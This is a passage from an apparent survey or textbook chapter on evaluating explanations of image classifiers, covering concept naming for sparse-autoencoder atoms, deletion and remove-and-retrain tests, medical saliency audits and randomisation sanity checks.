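Other tools compare a unit's activity with words. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, summarise three of them:

- **Network Dissection** measures how closely a neuron's activity matches concepts that people have labelled in images.
- **CLIP-Dissect** uses a vision-language model to compare the activity with a list of concepts from the user, so it needs no labelled images.
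- **MILAN** searches for a free-form phrase that fits the image regions where the neuron is active.

Choosing an atom's name from a fixed list can give the wrong name. If the list contains "trousers" and "snow" but not "ski pants", an atom that stands for ski pants will get a name that is too broad or that describes the background. MILAN doesn't use a fixed list, but Oikarinen and Weng note that it uses only the top 15 images.

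### Splitting, absorption and composition

All these methods are meant to find one name per atom, but a dictionary's atoms may not match human concepts. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) describe three types of mismatch.

In **splitting**, one concept breaks up into several atoms. For example, "striped belly" may become one atom for stripes and another for the belly region. Neither matches the concept well, so someone searching for a single atom could wrongly conclude that the network ignores striped bellies.

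In **absorption**, a general atom stops responding to some cases because a more specific atom covers them. A "yellow" atom might be active for most yellow birds but not for goldfinches, because a "goldfinch" atom already includes the colour. A user could then conclude that yellow played no part in the label "goldfinch".

The sparsity penalty encourages absorption because it favours one atom that combines "yellow" with the other goldfinch traits over two separate atoms, just as LASSO favoured the diagonal atom in the two-pixel picture.

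In **composition**, concepts that occur together share an atom. Yellow heads, yellow crowns and yellow throats often appear on the same birds, so one "yellow" atom may represent all three. Removing that atom tests all three at once, so the test can't show which part of the bird mattered.

### Matching groups of atoms to labels

Klotz and colleagues allow for splitting by matching each human label to a small group of atoms. They used CUB, an image collection in which people have marked 312 attributes of birds, and COCO, which has labels for 80 kinds of object. They trained four types of SAE, with 128 to 4,096 atoms, on the image representations of CLIP and DINOv2. CLIP is trained to match images with captions, and neither network is a classifier with a fixed set of labels. The study therefore tests whether atoms match the labels they are given, but it doesn't test whether they affect a class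 score.

The method counts an atom as active in an image if its coefficient is above zero. Precision P is the share of the atom's active images that have the attribute, and recall R is the share of images with the attribute in which the atom is active. The F score combines them:

F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

With β = 1, precision and recall count equally. With β = 0.5, precision counts for more. The procedure, called Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, adapts matching pursuit to yes-or-no data:

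1. Start with all the images that have the attribute.
2. Choose the atom whose active images best match the images still to be covered.
3. Remove the images that this atom covers, and repeat.
4. Stop after a fixed number of atoms, usually three, or when another atom no longer improves the group's F₁ score.

Suppose there are six pictures and the first four show a striped breast. The table gives the initial scores of three atoms.

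| Atom | Active in pictures | F₁ | F₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| B | 3 and 4 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| C | 1 to 6 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

Choosing the single atom with the highest F₁ gives C, which is active in every picture. The group method with F₀.₅ selects A, then B, and together they match the attribute perfectly.

A group counts as active when any of its atoms is active. This works when the atoms represent different cases of a concept, such as broad and fine stripes, but not when the concept requires both atoms to be active at once. In the "striped belly" example, a group made of "stripes" and "belly" would also respond to a plain belly.

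Groups of atoms matched the labels better than single atoms did for every type of SAE. A larger dictionary is more likely to match a label by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

### Changing one attribute

An atom can match a label without representing what the label names. The four images that most activated one atom matched to "sports ball" were all related to tennis, but one contained no visible ball. The atom seems to represent tennis scenes.

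To separate such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. In the bird pairs, a solid breast might become spotted while the bird's identity, pose and background stay the same. In the object pairs, the generator removes every instance of one object, such as an umbrella. After checking the pairs, they kept 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 object pairs.

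The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore) measures whether the matched atoms follow the edit. For each pair, δ_add is the change in the group for the added attribute: 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it stays the same. The change in the group for the removed attribute, δ_rem, works the same way. Averaging over all pairs gives

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

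If the "spotted" group switches on and the "solid" group switches off, the pair contributes 1 − (−1) = 2. If "solid" stays on, the pair contributes only 1. The object pairs involve only removals, so their maximum is 1.

People checked every object pair in the final set, but only the bird pairs that an automatic classifier had flagged. In a blind review of 150 unflagged bird pairs, they rejected 10.7%, so roughly one in ten of the other unflagged bird edits may be faulty.

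### Better matches, worse responses

Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. The next table gives the results for CLIP.

| SAE | Label match, birds | Response to edits, birds | Response to edits, objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Rises up to 2,048 atoms | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Falls in larger dictionaries |
| BatchTopK | Peaks at 512 | Similar to the label match | Falls in larger dictionaries |
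| Matryoshka | Peaks at 256 | Similar to the label match | Best at 2,048, but lower overall |
| JumpReLU | Mostly rises up to 4,096 | Roughly stable | Falls only at 4,096 |

For objects, label matches generally kept improving or levelled off as the dictionary grew, so they did not reveal the weaker responses. A large dictionary may contain many atoms that match an object's label because they respond to its usual surroundings, as the tennis atom did.

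Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, but the best size depends on the network. With DINOv2, the declines were milder, and the Matryoshka SAE responded best to bird edits at the largest sizes.

On the bird attributes, every SAE scored well below a supervised probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the same representations with the attribute labels. The labels give the probe an advantage, but its success still shows that the network represents more of these attributes than the atoms recover.

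Several common measures barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones:

- **The monosemanticity score**, which measures how similar an atom's activating images are, hardly changed on either collection.
- **The feature monosemanticity score**, which uses a trained predictor to relate atoms to attributes, hardly changed on birds but did fall on objects.
- **CKNNA**, which checks whether images that are close together in the original representation stay close in the code, was higher for the untrained SAE.

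For the untrained SAE, the label match fell clearly and TAPAScore fell to nearly zero. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the first two measures because they were designed for individual atoms, and Klotz and colleagues averaged them over whole dictionaries.

Matching also depends on the quality of the labels. For "orange upperparts", three of the four top images showed orange birds without that label, because the orange was on the underside. The atoms had captured the colour but not its position. For "striped breast", one top image showed stripes that the annotators had missed, which lowered the score of a correct atom. Atoms also cannot be matched to concepts that the annotators left out.

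### A score based on captions

Chiaburu and colleagues avoid a fixed list of labels by having a language model write the name. They adapted a method for language models, the autointerpretability score, to images:

1. Train an SAE on the patch tokens of an image network.
2. Find the ten images that activate an atom most, divide each into a 4-by-4 grid, and have a captioning model describe every cell.
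3. Give a language model the captions from five of these images, with the atom's activation in each cell on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask what the active cells have in common.
4. Give a language model this explanation and the captions from the other five top images and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activation in each cell.
5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

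A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the atom's activations, and 0 means no linear relationship. When the researchers shuffled the captions, the average score fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the predictions depend on what the captions describe.

An explanation can score highly and help to predict an atom's activity but still leave out something else that activates it. One atom's explanation, "green vegetation", scored 0.76. But among the examples used to write that explanation, a cell showing blue sky and clouds had an activation of 6, compared with 5 for a cell of green grass.

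To check the score against human judgment, Chiaburu and colleagues showed participants the top images for two atoms, one for branches and one for water. The participants named each atom and then predicted where it would be active in ten more images. The researchers excluded people with missing or very vague answers, which left 16.

The language model and the participants tended to do well on the same images. The correlation was 0.62 over 14 images, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The analysis left out six other images in which the atom was inactive everywhere. The language model scored higher than the average participant on both atoms, at 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water.

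Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that the small sample makes the correlation imprecise. The correlation also compares images, not atoms, and two easily named atoms cannot show whether the score would rank thousands of atoms as people would.

The captions also discard visual detail, and many of the resulting explanations use generic words. The grid can cut through objects, and both the captioning model and the language model can make mistakes. A low score may therefore reflect a poor description of the images rather than an unclear atom. Chiaburu and colleagues suggest that newer vision-language models could do the task directly from the images.

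### Measures that disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues then compared the caption-based score with six standard measures of SAE quality, using three types of SAE, three image networks and three image collections. The measures included reconstruction quality, sparsity, the similarity between atoms and the monosemanticity score. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation with an absolute value above 0.6, and two of those correlations had the opposite sign from what the researchers expected. For instance, sparser codes were associated with dictionaries whose atoms were more alike. The caption-based score and the monosemanticity score did not correlate strongly with each other or with any other measure.

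Which units look more interpretable can change depending on the measure. For DINOv2 on bird images, SAE atoms had a higher caption-based score than the network's own neurons (0.35 vs. 0.28) but a lower monosemanticity score (0.050 vs. 0.060).

Some of these results may be specific to the SAEs. The TopK version kept 20% of its 12,288 atoms active for each patch, so it used about 2,460 atoms to describe a token of at most 768 numbers. Klotz and colleagues kept 32 active. The three types of SAE also had very different levels of sparsity, so a correlation with sparsity mostly reflects differences between the types. The disagreement is a good reason not to rely on a single measure, but it does not show which measure is right.

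### Small changes to the input

An atom's name is less useful if the atom switches on or off when the picture has hardly changed. The most detailed evidence on this comes from language models. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 by changing one token (a word or part of a word).

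After a word was replaced with a synonym, the text shared only 66–73% of its most active atoms with the original. However, the replacement did not switch on or off any of the individually selected atoms, which were those with the highest or lowest activations. The atoms that changed were therefore probably in between.

Deliberate attacks had larger effects. One well-chosen token could reduce the overlap to about 20–30%, and attacks aimed at single atoms could switch off about 90% of those selected. Simple classifiers could still predict the text's topic from the model's activations almost as well as before, so the attacks had changed the list of atoms far more than the information about the topic.

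These figures do not carry over directly to images, where there is no exact equivalent of replacing a word. Klotz and colleagues provide a more direct test by editing pictures. Changing one bird attribute switched the atom groups for other attributes on or off in 21% of cases, and removing an object did so in 12%. They consider these rates low, but each bird has many attributes, so at a rate of one in five a single edit can alter much of the explanation. Faulty edits may account for some of these changes.

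Unrelated atoms can also become active without changing the predicted class. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) shows this by adding random noise to the SAE's code for a picture of a rose hip. The result does not show that a small change to the picture would have the same effect, because the noise was added to the code.

Conversely, a classifier can become more robust without its codes becoming more stable. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained a vision transformer further on blurred pictures. This raised its accuracy on new blurred pictures from 65% to 75%, but hardly changed the similarity between the codes of sharp and blurred versions of a picture. The stability of the atoms is therefore a poor guide to the stability of the label, and needs to be tested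 separately.

### When the viewer supplies the meaning

A saliency map has no step for naming what it highlights, so the viewer must guess the meaning from one picture. Sharma gives the example of a heatmap over an aircraft's fuselage or wing, which does not show whether the network responded to the shape, the markings or something that usually appears nearby. In the astronaut photograph, a bright area over the legs could mean trousers, boots or a standing person.

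An atom's name is a guess, as is a viewer's reading of a heatmap, but the name applies to many pictures, so it can be tested. If an atom stands for ski pants, it should be active for ski pants indoors and inactive for empty snow. However, a wrong name affects every explanation that uses the atom, whereas misreading a heatmap affects only one. Showing typical crops beside the name, including some with weaker activations, lets the user judge whether the name fits.

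## Tests that delete what the explanation marks as important

An explanation ranks the parts of an image (pixels, regions or atoms) by importance. Deletion tests remove the top-ranked parts and measure how quickly the class score falls. It should fall quickly if the ranking is faithful, but it can also fall because the damaged image is unlike those the network was trained on.

### Deletion and insertion curves

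Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the best-known version of the test together with RISE:

1. Sort the pixels by their importance in the saliency map.
2. Remove them in small steps, most important first, and record the probability of the class after each step.
3. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and calculate the area under the curve.

A small area under the deletion curve means the probability fell early. The insertion test starts from an empty canvas and adds pixels in the same order, so a large area is better. Neither test needs a person to say where the evidence should be. If a classifier recognises cars partly by the road, a map that marks the road can score well, even though a comparison with an outline of the car would count the road as an error.

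For example, a classifier might compute min(x₁ + x₂, 1) on an image with four lit pixels, ignoring the third and fourth. Removing a pixel sets it to 0.

| Order given by the map | Scores during deletion | Area | Scores during insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.375 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 |
| 1, 3, 2, 4 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.625 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 |
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.875 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.375 |

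The insertion test cannot distinguish the first two maps, because one relevant pixel is enough to reach the full score. The deletion test can, because the score falls only after both relevant pixels are removed.

Some images lose their label quickly no matter which pixels are removed. To account for this, *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) also removes the pixels in reverse order, least relevant first, and measures the area between the two curves. For the first map in the table, the reverse order gives an area of 0.875, so the area between the curves is 0.5, compared with −0.5 for the last map.

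Both tests need a replacement for missing pixels. For insertion, Petsiuk and colleagues start with a heavily blurred copy of the image, because an oval patch of pixels on a plain canvas might look like a balloon. For deletion, they use a constant grey, because a good classifier can often guess what a small blurred region contains from its surroundings. They describe the aim of deletion as fooling the classifier quickly, but a grey patch can do that without removing any evidence, as happened with the flatworm that became a "crossword puzzle".

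Deletion and insertion also favour different kinds of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) varied the coarseness of one method's maps for MobileNetV2 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Sharper maps did better on deletion and more spread-out ones on insertion, which may explain why RISE does so well on insertion. The paper treats deletion as the better test because its first steps stay close to a real image, while the paper's insertion test starts from a solid black image.

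### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested how much accuracy a classifier loses because damaged images are unfamiliar to it. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet50 trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained enough information to identify most pictures, and most of the original drop came from unfamiliar input.

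Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), builds this correction in:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top 10% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.
5. Do the same with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed.

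A better map should leave the new network with less to learn from, so lower accuracy is better. Hooker and colleagues first checked the method on artificial data with 16 inputs, of which only four were informative. They removed the uninformative inputs first, which is the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, as if the order were good, but with retraining it stayed flat until 75% of the inputs were gone and only the informative ones were left to remove.

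The next table gives some of the results for ImageNet. SmoothGrad-Squared works like SmoothGrad but squares each noisy gradient map before averaging.

| Pixels removed | Random order | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad-Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.65% | 72.94% | 73.17% | 69.35% |
| 30% | 71.02% | 72.22% | 72.72% | 60.28% |
| 50% | 69.13% | 70.97% | 72.03% | 41.55% |
| 70% | 67.06% | 70.72% | 71.68% | 29.45% |
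| 90% | 63.53% | 66.75% | 68.20% | 11.09% |

The gradient and Integrated Gradients did slightly worse than a random order at every level. Hooker and colleagues concluded that these methods and guided backpropagation were no better than random at finding informative pixels, and that ordinary SmoothGrad did not help. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and the closely related VarGrad clearly beat the random order.

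### How later work revised the finding

The paper by Hooker and colleagues already contained part of the explanation. The basic methods give pixels positive or negative values, and the researchers ranked the pixels from most positive to most negative, so those with a strong negative influence stayed in the image until the end. When they squared the values, so that only size counted, the same methods did slightly better than random.

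The shape of the removed area matters much more. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed either scattered random pixels or a single random rectangle of the same total area from bird photographs, without using information about any network. With half of each image gone, retrained networks were 70.99% accurate when the pixels were scattered and 28.15% when they formed a rectangle. A network can infer scattered pixels from their neighbours, but not the contents of a large hole. ROAR's random order removed scattered pixels, so SmoothGrad-Squared's lead may come partly from removing connected areas. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared tended to remove whole objects.

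Song and colleagues then blurred saliency maps before running the test. Blurring uses neither the network nor the image, so it cannot add information about how the network decides. In symbols,

I(Z; k(A) | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

where A is the map, k is the blur, X is the image and Z stands for the network and explanation method behind the map. I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Yet blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, covering three image collections, nine kinds of map and three removal levels.

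They also construct a case in which a map that doesn't depend on the network gets a better ROAR score than one that does. An image has two random black-or-white pixels, and its label is the colour of the first. One map marks the pixel the network relies on, which may be either. The other always marks the first pixel. Removing the first pixel always destroys the information about the label, so the second map scores better. ROAR measures how much information the marked pixels carry about the label, which can differ from how much a particular network used them.

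The inequality does not prove that a blurred map ranks pixels badly, and some of the improvement may be genuine because averaging can remove speckle. Still, a difference in ROAR scores between a speckled map and a smooth one is weak evidence about faithfulness. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. When pixels were removed in the order given by Integrated Gradients, accuracy did not drop until 70% of them were gone. Grad-CAM and the fixed-area masks of Fong and colleagues did well, and the paper's own method matched them only after its maps were smoothed.

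Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that redundancy causes a further problem. If two parts of an image each identify the class, a retrained network can learn to use whichever part remains, even if the original network used only the other. A flat ROAR curve therefore does not show that a map marked the wrong pixels. The 2018 result is best read as a warning about single-pixel rankings, not as proof that gradient maps are unrelated to the networks they explain.

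### ROAD and the shape of the hole

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the positions of the missing pixels, a cue that the original never had, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), Rong, Leemann and colleagues measured this effect by training a network on the masks alone, with no image content. On CIFAR-10 it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on full images.

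This leak can give a faithful map a poor score. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. The map marks the object, and removing the object leaves a grey hole on the same side. The retrained network can classify the image from the hole's position, so its accuracy stays high, which the test counts against the map.

Rong and colleagues hide the hole by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

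x = (1/6) × (sum of the four direct neighbours) + (1/12) × (sum of the four diagonal neighbours)

If some neighbours are missing too, the computer solves for all the missing values together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot detect the averaging. For example, if two adjacent pixels are missing on either side of an edge between brightness 0.2 and 0.8, the fill gives them 0.37 and 0.63 before the noise. This softens the edge but leaves no obvious patch.

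With the old fill, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave unrelated rankings of eight saliency methods, with a correlation of −0.01. With the new fill, the correlation rose to 0.61. Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad was the worst of its four variants in one order and the best in the other with the old fill, but came first in both with the new one. The squared version that had done so well on ImageNet came third. The fill can therefore change the rankings considerably, but the two studies used different images, so this result does not directly overturn the earlier ranking.

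Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. Rong and colleagues therefore skip retraining and call the test remove and debias (ROAD). This cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. It also means the test examines the network that the maps are supposed to explain. But ROAD does not remove the advantage of smooth maps. When Song and colleagues repeated their experiment with ROAD, blurring improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons.

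### Four ways to remove a patch from a breast scan

In a breast MRI study published in September 2026, Poolpol and colleagues tested whether the choice of fill changes which saliency method looks best. They used 1,022 single-breast scans labeled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant", including 116 for testing. They deleted patches in steps of 5% and in four ways. Three replace a patch with black, white or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth blocks the transformer's attention to the patch, so the patch plays no part in the computation. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for some of the methods, where lower is better.

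| Method | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method scored within 0.01 of a random order. The black and white values lay outside the range of any test scan, so the network probably reacted to the patches themselves. Blocking attention separated the methods from a random order much more clearly, and Poolpol and colleagues consider it the most principled choice.

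They conclude that rankings depend strongly on the removal method, but the table supports the narrower claim that the removal method mainly changes how far the best methods beat a random order. Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted rollout were the best two under all four removal methods, and the differences between them were small, with overlapping confidence intervals. A study that used only black patches could have concluded that saliency maps were useless for this network.

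The result also depends on which part of the curve one measures. With attention blocked, gradient-weighted rollout was slightly ahead over the first 30% of the patches (0.110 compared with 0.117), while Grad-CAM was ahead on insertion (0.637 compared with 0.621). These differences are again small for a sample of 116 scans.

### Mammograms and scores corrected for chance

Medical studies often compare saliency maps with a radiologist's outline of the lesion instead of running deletion tests. Jaheen used both methods in the audit *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026). Dense breast tissue can hide cancers on a mammogram because many cancers also look white. Jaheen asked whether saliency maps are also worse in dense tissue.

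The audit covered 1,345 mammograms with malignant lesions from 751 patients. Of these mammograms, 632 showed dense breasts and 713 showed non-dense breasts. Jaheen trained three types of convolutional network to tell malignant from benign lesions, and explained each image with networks that had not been trained on that patient's images. The saliency methods were Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion.

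The simpler of two scores counts a hit if the brightest point of the map lies within 5 mm of the lesion. The other compares the saliency per unit of area inside and outside the lesion:

lift = log₂ [ (E / lesion area) / ((1 − E) / remaining breast area) ]

Here E is the lesion's share of all the saliency in the breast. The score corrects for chance, so a uniform map scores 0 whatever the lesion's size. The median lesion covers 1.3% of the breast, so a map with 2.6% of its saliency there scores about 1 bit. Each additional bit means that the ratio of the lesion's saliency share to its area share doubles. A small adjustment keeps the score finite when the lesion gets no saliency.

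The next table shows the score for dense breasts minus the score for non-dense ones. The adjusted figures account for lesion type, lesion size and other differences between the groups.

| Method | Lift, unadjusted | Lift, adjusted | Hits per 100 cancers, unadjusted | Hits per 100 cancers, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.86 | −0.15 | −14.1 | −7.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.62 | +0.10 | −10.4 | −3.7 |
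| Occlusion | −1.27 | −0.56 | −12.7 | −6.8 |

Grad-CAM's brightest point hit 44% of the lesions in dense breasts and 58% of those in non-dense breasts. A random point would hit slightly more often in dense breasts, so chance does not explain the gap. Much of it comes from the kind of cancer. Calcifications (clusters of tiny calcium specks) made up 58.7% of the lesions in dense breasts but 31.8% in the others, and they scored 1.81 bits lower than solid masses.

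After adjustment, only occlusion had a significant gap in lift, and most of that gap came from one type of network. When Jaheen let the effects of lesion type and the other factors vary by saliency method, no gap was significant. The adjustment may remove too much, since dense tissue can affect which cancers radiologists find.

Jaheen then replaced 1–20% of the breast pixels with a ROAD-style fill. In 94–99% of the images, removing the most salient pixels first lowered the score more than removing the least salient first. The maps therefore contained information about the networks, even though many missed the lesion.

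In a second deletion test, Jaheen checked whether the networks used the lesion at all by filling it in from the surrounding tissue and comparing the drop in the score with the drop after filling regions of the same shape elsewhere. The extra drop from filling in the lesion was smaller in dense breasts, both before and after adjustment. Some maps may therefore have missed the lesion because the network relied on something else. Comparing the maps only with the radiologist's outline would count these misses as errors of the saliency method. The audit used one collection of digitised film, and every image contained a lesion that a radiologist had found, so it does not cover cancers that dense tissue hides completely.

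### Removing atoms from the code

CRAFT's deletion test removes atoms instead of pixels. Fel and colleagues compute the code of an image, set the coefficient of the most important atom to zero, rebuild the activations from the remaining atoms, and run the rest of the network to get a new raw class score. They then remove the next most important atom, and so on. The insertion test starts with no atoms and restores them in order of importance. Sobol indices did better than TCAV scores on both tests.

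The earlier code (2.0, 0.5, 0) shows why this can happen. Its atoms have weights of 0.4, −1.0 and 3.0, so they contribute 0.8, −0.5 and 0 to the score.

| Ranking | Order of removal | Scores during deletion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope, as in TCAV | Third, first, second | 0.3, 0.3, −0.5, 0 | −0.02 |
| Sobol index | First, second, third | 0.3, −0.5, 0, 0 | −0.12 |
| Contribution | First, third, second | 0.3, −0.5, −0.5, 0 | −0.28 |

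Ranking the atoms by slope puts the absent third atom first, so the first deletion has no effect. Ranking them by Sobol index puts the second atom too early. Ranking them by contribution gives the best possible order in this example, which is consistent with the theorem about the penultimate layer.

Such curves compare rankings of the same atoms. They cannot show that the dictionary is good, because all three orders start from the same reconstruction and none tests the residual's contribution to the score.

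### Why pixel curves and atom curves are not comparable

CRAFT's area under the curve is not directly comparable with Grad-CAM's, because CRAFT's test deletes atoms and Grad-CAM's deletes pixels. Deleting 10% of a standard 224-by-224-pixel image removes about 5,000 pixels, while deleting 10% of a 20-atom dictionary removes two atoms, each of which can stand for a pattern that covers much of the image.

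The tests also differ in how they remove evidence. Greying out a pixel changes the input to the whole network, and early layers may respond to the grey pixel's edges. Deleting an atom skips those layers and changes the activations directly, but it may produce activations that no image would. Either side effect can lower the score even when no evidence has been removed, and there is no reason to expect the two drops to be equal.

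The tester must also choose how to handle the residual. The following curves are all reasonable for the two-pixel picture (1, 1), the classifier min(x₁ + x₂, 1) and the LASSO code with λ = 0.1.

| What one removes | Scores during deletion | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Left pixel, then right pixel | 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 |
| Diagonal atom, with the residual kept | 1, 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Diagonal atom, with the residual left out from the start | 1, 0 | 0.50 |
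| Diagonal atom, then the residual | 1, 0.14, 0 | 0.32 |
| Diagonal atom, then the two unused atoms, with the residual kept | 1, 0.14, 0.14, 0.14 | 0.28 |

Every row uses the same picture and classifier. The last four rows also use the same code, yet their areas differ by a factor of two. Schnake and colleagues therefore reject standard deletion scores for comparing DictXAI with pixel methods. Instead, they use each explanation to clean a network's training data and compare the resulting accuracy, which does not depend on the unit.

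### Cleaning watermarked digits

Schnake and colleagues took 5,000 MNIST digits and added a watermark to every training image of a "6". In separate experiments the watermark was a horizontal stripe in a fixed place, a dotted line in varying places, or a small signature in the bottom right corner. A network can then recognise a "6" by the watermark, which is a shortcut. The experiment had four steps:

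1. Train five copies of a small convolutional network on the watermarked data, each from a different random start.
2. Explain the networks' predictions with each method, and calculate how much the heatmap of each pixel, patch, wavelet or atom overlaps with the true position of the watermark.
3. Remove the elements with the largest average overlap from the training images.
4. Train on the cleaned images, then measure accuracy on test images in which the watermark appears equally often on all digits.

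In this test, removing what a good explanation marks as important should raise accuracy, whereas in ROAR it lowers accuracy. The table shows how much each method had removed when its accuracy peaked, and how far DictXAI's peak fell below the accuracy from training on images that never had a watermark.

| Watermark | Atoms removed, DictXAI | Pixels removed, LRP | DictXAI's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
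| Stripe | 2.8% (11 of 400) | 7.5% (59 of 784) | 0.7 points |
| Dotted line | 5.8% (23 of 400) | 9.6% (75 of 784) | 0.0 points |
| Signature | 1.0% (4 of 400) | 5.7% (45 of 784) | 0.2 points |

DictXAI had the highest accuracy for all three watermarks. Shapley values on small patches, LRP in terms of Fourier waves, WAM and CartoonX did not improve on the original network for the stripe or the dotted line. Damage to the cleaned images may explain the difference. Removing waves or wavelets distorted the whole picture, and replacing pixels or patches left grey areas with sharp edges. Subtracting atoms left a nearly normal digit with a faint trace of the watermark.

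The accuracies can be compared across methods, but the percentages can't, because atoms and pixels are different units. Removing 11 atoms instead of 59 pixels shows that the dictionary describes the stripe compactly, but not that DictXAI explains the network more faithfully than LRP.

Schnake and colleagues also used the watermark's true position to choose what to remove. This stands in for a person inspecting the explanations, but a real user would first have to notice that something was wrong. The experiment therefore tests how cleanly one can remove a known shortcut, and gives little evidence about whether the explanation would reveal an unknown one. It is also unclear how much the attribution step contributed. An atom shaped like the stripe overlaps with the stripe whatever the network does, so ranking the atoms by shape alone might have worked nearly as well.

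Some details of the training and testing weaken the result further. The main text describes training a fresh network on the cleaned data, but the supplement describes training the original networks for ten more rounds on about 500 cleaned images. Those images and the final test images seem to come from the same held-out digits, so the networks may have been trained on the test digits with different watermarks. This would inflate the accuracy of every method, including the clean comparison. Schnake and colleagues also report the best point on each test curve, which a user without that test data could not identify. With a test set of about 500 images, a shortfall of 0.2 points is one image.

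The task also suits a dictionary of image parts unusually well, because the watermark is a simple added pattern and the dictionary learned its atoms from the watermarked images. In photographs, a shortcut such as snow behind a husky has no fixed outline and varies from picture to picture, so deleting a few atoms might not remove it.

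## Tests against random networks, random dictionaries and known answers

Unlike deletion tests, which change the picture, randomisation tests keep the picture and replace the trained network with a random one. If the explanation stays the same, it does not depend on what the network learned, so it cannot explain the network's decisions. An edge detector is the extreme case because it uses no network, yet it outlines objects, often where a person would expect the evidence to be. For a dictionary, one can randomise either the network or the dictionary itself.

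### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied this idea to saliency maps in three ways:

- **Cascading randomisation** replaces the weights of the output layer with random numbers, then those of the layer below it as well, and so on down to the input. After each step, one compares the new map with the original.
- **Independent randomisation** replaces one layer's weights at a time and leaves the other layers trained.
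- **Label randomisation** shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them. The network memorises over 95% of the shuffled labels but can only guess the labels of new images.

The networks were Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and smaller ones trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed when the weights or labels were random. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. With shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

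Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. A bird was still visible in their maps after several blocks of layers had been made random, but the signs of the pixel values were scrambled. The bird remained visible because both methods multiply by the picture. For example, if a picture has four pixels, (1, 1, 0, 0), and two networks have unrelated random slopes, gradient times input gives the dark pixels 0 in both networks. Ignoring signs, the rank correlation between the two maps is therefore either 1 or 0.78. With signs, it averages 0. A person looking at the maps sees the two lit pixels both times and may take them for an explanation.

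Even the plain gradient of a random network can show edges. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network with a single convolutional filter, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which units around it are active. In a uniform area, the pattern of active units is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is the same too. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge appears in the saliency map whatever the filter's weights are.

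### Objections to the test

A map can also look the same for a trained network and a random one because it is correct for both. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a good map for the trained network marks the digit, and a random network may respond to the digit too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore changed the task. They deleted the bottom half of about half the digits and trained a network to classify digits as complete or incomplete. On complete digits, the guided backpropagation maps of this network clearly differed from those of a random network.

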